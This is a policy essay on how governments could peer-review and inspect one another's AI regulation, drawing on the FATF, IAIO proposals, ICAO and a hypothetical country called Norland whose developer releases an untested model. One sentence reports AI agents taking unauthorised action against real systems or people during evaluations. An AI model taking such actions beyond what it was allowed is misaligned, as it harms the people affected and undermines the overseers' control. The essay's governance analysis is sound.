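Ho and colleagues proposed an organisation that would mainly set standards and help countries apply them, though they did not commit themselves to certification. It might also monitor compliance if states had reason to undercut one another. The lightest form of monitoring is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Bodies such as the FATF go further by examining a country's rules and sometimes its enforcement. The most intrusive option would be to detect and inspect large data centres, partly on the IAEA's model.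 Ho and colleagues warned that states would find it harder to agree on a more intrusive system. They also expected standard setting to be slow compared with AI progress, so a smaller group of leading AI states might have to handle urgent risks first.

### What would happen to a country that failed?

Trager and colleagues propose that countries refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips, AI models and other inputs to uncertified countries. Certification would be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, because a government could still block them for other reasons.

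The most original part of the plan is its rule on who must impose these limits. Punishing another country is usually costly, and each government would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade limits a condition of certification, after some lead time. A certified country that kept buying from an uncertified one could then lose its own certificate and be shut out as well. Punishing an offender would become the default, and governments would have to organise and change the international rules to avoid it.

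Trager and colleagues saw two drawbacks. Founding members would need more political will to accept such a rule than a voluntary one. The arrangement could also break down if a very large market left, because the remaining members would then lose much more by keeping their barriers up. Trager and colleagues thought the strict version might then become voluntary, if the regime survived at all.

Under the IAIO plan, a country would also be treated as unsafe until it passed an assessment, whereas a country stays off the FATF's lists unless someone finds serious failings. This would put more pressure on countries that avoid assessment. But no country would have a certificate at the start, so the lead time would have to be long enough to assess all the important ones.

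Shankar was more doubtful about sanctions, but admired how the FATF had grown from a G7 project into a body that includes China, and had extended its work to terrorist financing after the September 2001 attacks. The FATF had also encouraged countries to set up financial intelligence units, which use similar methods to investigate suspicious transactions. Shankar thought that national AI safety institutes could play the same role for AI, and that regional bodies could adapt global standards to local risks.

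Shankar did not think that the FATF's periodic assessments and lists would carry over easily to AI. A FATF listing threatens a country's supply of money, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Governments might restrict a risky country's access to advanced AI or to the cloud computing that runs it, but the G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. Shankar therefore argued for copying the way the FATF grew and its network of national agencies, but did not propose mutual evaluation.

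The Hiroshima Process also lacks standards against which peers could assess a government. Its code of conduct, published in October 2023, covers how organisations that develop advanced AI should behave, but not what laws governments should pass or how they should enforce them. According to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays by outside experts and company staff, the OECD then began work on a way to monitor the organisations that adopt the code. A mutual evaluation would need a second set of standards, addressed to states.

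In a chapter of the same collection, Julia Morse, the political scientist who developed the idea of market enforcement, discussed when each kind of institution fits. If governments do not yet agree that AI is dangerous, Morse suggested a scientific panel like the one on climate change. If they agree on the risks and good practice would contain them, a body that sets standards, as the Basel Committee does for banks, might be enough. A FATF-type body fits when some risks are clear but governments expect others not to follow the rules.

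Morse said that leaving punishment to outsiders works only if they have clear reasons of their own to punish offenders. The FATF leaves it to banks, and ICAO leaves it to governments that can ban unsafe airlines. Banks have such reasons because dealing with a listed country's customers can get them into trouble with their own regulators. SCSP assumed that investors would react similarly to a bad review of an AI regulator, but offered only the financial precedent in support.

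Morse also saw advantages in starting small. Governments are more willing to accept close monitoring and frequent changes to standards when the standards are not legally binding. Informal bodies work best among like-minded states, though they have to work harder to be accepted by other states. Morse suggested beginning with a danger on which most governments agree, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, and leaving military AI until later. Governments could do this without settling every definition. They have agreed on 13 international instruments against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on a definition of terrorism itself.

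### Proposals from 2026

More recent work has added some parts of a possible system. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up a suggestion by Lennart Heim, who co-authored the IAIO plan, and his colleagues.

 

Heim and colleagues compared cloud-computing providers to banks, since regulated activity has to pass through both, and suggested using the FATF's combination of common standards and peer review. Developers could evade reporting by splitting a training run among several providers, much as criminals split large payments to stay below reporting limits. The comparison breaks down for a company that trains models on its own chips, because no intermediary can report the training.

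Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, proposed a roadmap for the annual UN meetings on AI that were due to begin in July 2026. It includes a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism", which consists of minimum requirements for documentation and disclosure, templates that countries could use to recognise one another's rules, and a UN platform to help them. None of these is a peer review of governments, but a government asked to accept another's rules as equal to its own will want to know whether they are enforced, and peer review is one way to find out.

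*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), an academic paper on how to compare countries, covers eight jurisdictions and concludes that no single law or strategy is enough to judge any of them. The European Union and South Korea have comprehensive AI statutes, while Britain asks its existing regulators to apply common principles, and China spreads its rules across laws on platforms, content, data and cybersecurity. The framework therefore assesses all of a country's policies together, as they stood on a fixed date. Peer reviewers would need a similar approach, or they would favour countries with one large AI law.

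None of these proposals is a complete peer-review scheme. SCSP suggested peer review but did not describe a procedure, and Trager and colleagues worked out a procedure for a different method. A usable scheme would also need rules for appointing assessors, handling secrets, grading countries and settling disputes over the grades.

### Reviews that already exist

Intergovernmental bodies already assess national AI policies, though much more gently than the FATF assesses measures against money laundering. In February 2026, the OECD published the technical paper for its OECD.AI Index, which combines 28 indicators to show how far countries have carried out the organisation's recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). The recommendation covers five areas of national policy. OECD staff prepared the index with outside experts. Government delegates discussed the methods and results in committee but did not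 examine one another's countries.

The index does not test enforcement the way an on-site visit would, and countries that do badly face no consequences. The OECD states that the index is not meant as a ranking, does not measure implementation in absolute terms and does not prescribe policies. So far it covers only OECD members, which leaves out China. The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit is even less demanding. According to Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments*, it helps officials set priorities and compare what other countries have done.

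UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, offers readiness assessments to countries that want to apply its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Many countries have completed one, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, a survey by the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

The OECD could try out peer review of AI rules without founding a new organisation. It already has a working party of government officials on AI, and its Working Group on Bribery has long experience of examining reluctant members. The OECD's AI recommendation would first need more specific requirements, because reviewers cannot fail a country against a standard that leaves the choice of policies to each government.

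## How would an evaluation of a country's AI rules work, and where could it fail?

No group of governments has yet put a country's AI rules through a mutual evaluation, so the example here is imaginary. Suppose a country called Norland has two developers of frontier models. Its law requires them to test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before releasing it, and to report serious incidents to an AI regulator. Assessors from other governments rate Norland's technical compliance based on this law. They also rate its effectiveness on one outcome, which is whether the regulator finds breaches and makes companies correct them.

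Suppose also that one developer has breached the rules. It tested a model in March, changed it substantially in May and released it in June without repeating the tests. The regulator has the March results on file but does not know about the change.

### Agreeing on a standard

A peer-review group could probably start work sooner than a central auditor, because its soft-law standards would not need a treaty, while an auditor with legal powers usually does. Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), argues for a treaty organisation that would monitor compliance, but concedes that the IAEA's founding statute took many years to conclude.

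The members would still have to agree on what Norland's law should contain, and existing laws give them little to build on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Peru. At the end of July 2026, only 22 per cent of these provisions were legally binding, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provision in force.

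Norland's two duties are even rarer. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have some provision on testing or verification, but most of these provisions specify a kind of test but don't define what counts as failing it. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether South Korea does too. Ten jurisdictions have no rule of their own requiring serious AI incidents to be reported, although EU law requires it in France and Germany.

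Similar laws can also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international agreements, whose thresholds differ even more, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

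None of the 20 jurisdictions is the United States or China. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, included both in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which compares 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. It found relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards in 16 countries, but found such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only six. Reviewers of the United States would also have to decide how much one state's law counts towards a national rating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists California's law on safety frameworks and incident reporting among the main new requirements.

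Evaluations can begin while compliance is low, as the FATF's poor ratings in 2012 show. A standard can require much more than countries currently do, as long as the members agree on what it says. Incident reporting looks like the easiest subject to agree on. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to a developer that fails to send it. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three had both a deadline and a penalty or other consequence.

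Assessors could check Norland's law against each part of the standard. If the law names the regulator, allows 72 hours and imposes fines, but applies only after an incident has caused harm, Norland might be rated largely compliant with a standard that also covers near misses. Its testing rule would be harder to grade. Assessors could confirm that the law requires tests, but they could not judge whether the tests were strict enough until governments agreed on what a model must do to pass.

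### Finding the assessors

The team assessing Norland would need a lawyer, someone who has run a regulator and at least two people who know how to test models. Such testers are scarce. In the World Internet Conference comparison, fewer than 40 per cent of countries (nine at most) had relatively stable capacity for safety audits and red teaming, in which specialists look for a model's weaknesses.

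The number of experts needed depends heavily on how often evaluations take place. If those 24 countries evaluated one another every six years, with two technical experts on each team, the nine would have to lend about eight experts a year between them, which seems manageable. On a two-year cycle they would have to lend about 24 a year, and their own governments need the same people to test models at home.

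A central organisation could hire permanent staff instead of training a new team for each visit. But peers are working regulators, so they know which excuses are plausible and may know from experience whether Norland warns its neighbours about incidents that affect them. They also take what they learn back to their own agencies.

Rivalry between countries is the more awkward problem. Norland might fear that an assessor from a hostile government would collect secrets or mark it down for political reasons. Using a central body's own staff as assessors would not remove the risk of spying, since Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. If Norland could exclude its rivals, its assessors would come from friendly countries, which have less reason to ask hard questions.

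A mixed team supported by a technically strong secretariat would probably work best. It could borrow staff from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose member institutes have already tested models together. Independent testers could also help. METR, for example, has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. But according to Schwab and colleagues, such organisations test unreleased models only by voluntary arrangement with the developers, and often have only days to do it.

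### What the assessors would see

In Norland, the assessors read the law, interview officials and go through the regulator's files. They do not test models or look at training methods, so companies do not have to reveal most of their secrets. This is the main advantage over an audit with access to the laboratories. However, the assessors cannot see the breach, because the March results look complete and nothing in the file shows that the company released a different model.

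The assessors could still discover why the regulator missed the untested model. They would ask how it checks that the model a company tested is the one it released, how often it repeats a company's tests and how many breaches it has found. If it has found none, either both companies obey the law or nobody has looked for breaches. Under the FATF's burden of proof, Norland would have to show which is true, and it could not. It would get a poor grade for effectiveness even though no assessor knew about the untested model.

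Peer review can expose a regulator that takes companies at their word. It would be much less likely to detect that a company had deceived a regulator despite reasonable checks, because the assessors would be reading the same false records.

Evaluators would have few records to read in many countries. Schwab and colleagues found 136 testing provisions, 90 of which allow or require organisations to assess themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority.

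Interviews can also correct a misleading impression from the law. Assessors who counted only statutes would underrate both Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI, even though the guidance is formally non-binding.

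Inspectors with access to Norland's developer could compare the released model with the one the developer had tested, and rerun the tests. Running a model can reveal things that no file contains. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. But Scholefield and colleagues quote the same institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, and they note that changing a prompt's wording can alter the result.

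When evaluators are judging a regulator, then, protecting secrets is probably worth losing evidence. It is not worth it when they need to know whether a particular model is dangerous. Partial sharing is also possible. The IAEA, for example, lets a few staff see intelligence from national governments under nondisclosure agreements, and punishes leaks. Trager and colleagues think similar rules would help with AI, but expect the leading states to withhold some information anyway.

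A government may also withhold information about its own work. An American executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

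A government might show reviewers in confidence what it will not publish. If it refused to do even that, the FATF's rules suggest that the reviewers should finish the report with the available evidence and count the gap against the country. That would keep a secretive government from earning a good grade, but the other members would still not know whether its tests worked.

The evaluation would not cover military AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes, and Korea's law has a similar exemption. Huang would leave military uses to separate treaties. But one model can serve both civilian and military users, and Norland could move an embarrassing project to its defence ministry to avoid review. Reviewers could at least ask who grants exemptions and whether a model loses its exemption when a company sells it to the public.

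### Keeping the rating up to date

Suppose the plenary rates Norland "largely compliant" for its law and "low" for effectiveness. Norland cannot easily dismiss these grades as the opinion of a remote bureaucracy, because the officials who adopt them run similar systems and will face the same examination. The bigger problem is that the grades would soon be out of date.

On the FATF's six-year cycle, a country that received its report at the end of 2020 would be due for another at the end of 2026. The first report would have come out before ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act. A single evaluation takes up to 18 months, and by the end Norland's developers might have replaced every model the assessors discussed. Some rules need reviewing far more often. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Heim and Koessler to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months.

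ICAO, a permanent auditor, monitors countries continuously and can demand information from them between audits. A group that borrows its assessors would find this hard to do.

The Financial Stability Board uses a faster form of peer review. In its thematic reviews, the Board examines all its members at once on how they apply one standard, mainly through a questionnaire. It issued detailed standards on bankers' pay in September 2009 and published its first review of how members applied them in March 2010. An AI group could review incident reporting one year and testing rules the next. Norland would then learn about its gap on near misses within months. But a questionnaire relies on what governments report about themselves, so it would be unlikely to uncover the regulator's failure to check which model a company had released.

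Evaluators cannot judge effectiveness so quickly, however fast the technology moves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect companies' practices or actual harm. A regulator needs time to find breaches before evaluators can judge whether it corrects them. A sensible timetable might therefore include a thematic review of the rules every year, a full evaluation of enforcement about every three years, and an extra visit after a serious incident.

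Between visits, Norland could be responsible for announcing changes to its AI rules. ICAO requires states to notify it when their rules differ from its standards. Huang credits this modest duty with creating a habit of compliance, because other states can see who deviates.

### Who would play the part of the banks?

The governments that adopt the report could, at least in principle, punish Norland by restricting its access to markets and technology, while a central auditor would have no obvious way to punish it. But a company that uses Norland's models, unlike a bank with customers in a grey-listed country, has little reason of its own to reduce its dealings there, especially if the models are good and cheap.

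Export controls on advanced chips could hurt Norland if it imports them. They would be useless against the United States, which is a main source of the controls. China already faces American restrictions for strategic reasons, so a bad rating would add little and a good one might not lift them. China would probably also see such a penalty as part of its rivalry with the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) criticises export controls as a "zero-sum game mindset" that leaves less room for cooperation.

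Cloud providers could refuse to rent computing power to developers in a low-rated country. This would work against a small country whose companies rent their computing power, but it would do little to a developer with its own data centres. The American government is also unlikely to let a committee of foreign officials decide whom American providers may serve.

Market access gives other countries some power over American and Chinese companies, because those countries are large customers. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's availability or require its withdrawal. Using that power against every model from one country would be far more drastic and would also hurt European companies that rely on those models. Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's view that even enforcement against individual frontier developers is politically fragile. A ban also has little effect once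 a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

The IAIO's trade limits would face the same obstacle, and the FATF has never grey-listed a G7 member. Pressure on the two leading AI powers would have to be milder than exclusion, and do little enough economic harm to the countries applying it that they could sustain it.

Extra testing might meet both conditions. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has testing bodies review one another, and its rules stop countries from demanding duplicate tests. An AI group could adapt this by having members accept tests supervised by Norland if it had a good rating, and letting each of them retest Norland's models before allowing their sale if it had a poor one. Retesting would delay Norland's developers in every market, which would give them a reason to want a better regulator at home.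 None of the main AI proposals contains this scheme, and its weakness is that many importing countries lack the testers to carry it out.

Large buyers could apply pressure sooner. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires a check before release and another after a major update, which is what Norland's developer skipped. Banks could also apply pressure. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates already expects the firms it supervises to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Financial supervisors elsewhere could ask for closer checks on suppliers from countries with poor ratings, which would give banks the same motive as the FATF's lists do.

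### Combining peer review with inspection

Norland's case suggests a division of labour:

| Task | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the law contains the agreed duties | Peer review | The text is public |
| Judge whether the regulator enforces them | Peer review | Files and interviews usually suffice, and fellow regulators know the work |
| Confirm that a company tested the model it released | Inspection | Someone must examine the model |
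| Find an undeclared training run | Inspection | The government may not know about it, or may be hiding it |

The World Internet Conference proposes a similar progression for checking safety commitments, from reviewing records to testing how models behave to technical verification. The last stage might include hardware that can confirm how a company used its chips, and audits that do not expose private data. Governments could begin with the records, since the more technical methods still need development.

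Aviation already combines international and national checks. Alongside ICAO's audits, the American aviation regulator separately assesses whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards, and it can bar a country's airlines if its authority does not. Trager and colleagues suggest that leading AI states could run similar programmes, but warn that additional demands on foreign companies could make international certification less attractive.

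For AI, peer reviewers could instead order a few inspections. In Norland, they might choose one released model at random and ask a team from several national safety institutes to examine it at a secure site in the country. The team would tell the reviewers only whether the model matched the one in the regulator's file and whether the test results held up. It would probably discover the change made in May without revealing how the company trains its models. Norland would have to agree to these inspections when it joined, because a government with something to hide would refuse them later.

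Neither method is suited to an emergency. Scholefield and colleagues propose giving a network of safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable, which is a much larger transfer of power than peer review requires. Without that authority, only Norland's own regulator could stop a dangerous model in time, and the peer reviewers would examine how well it had acted afterwards.
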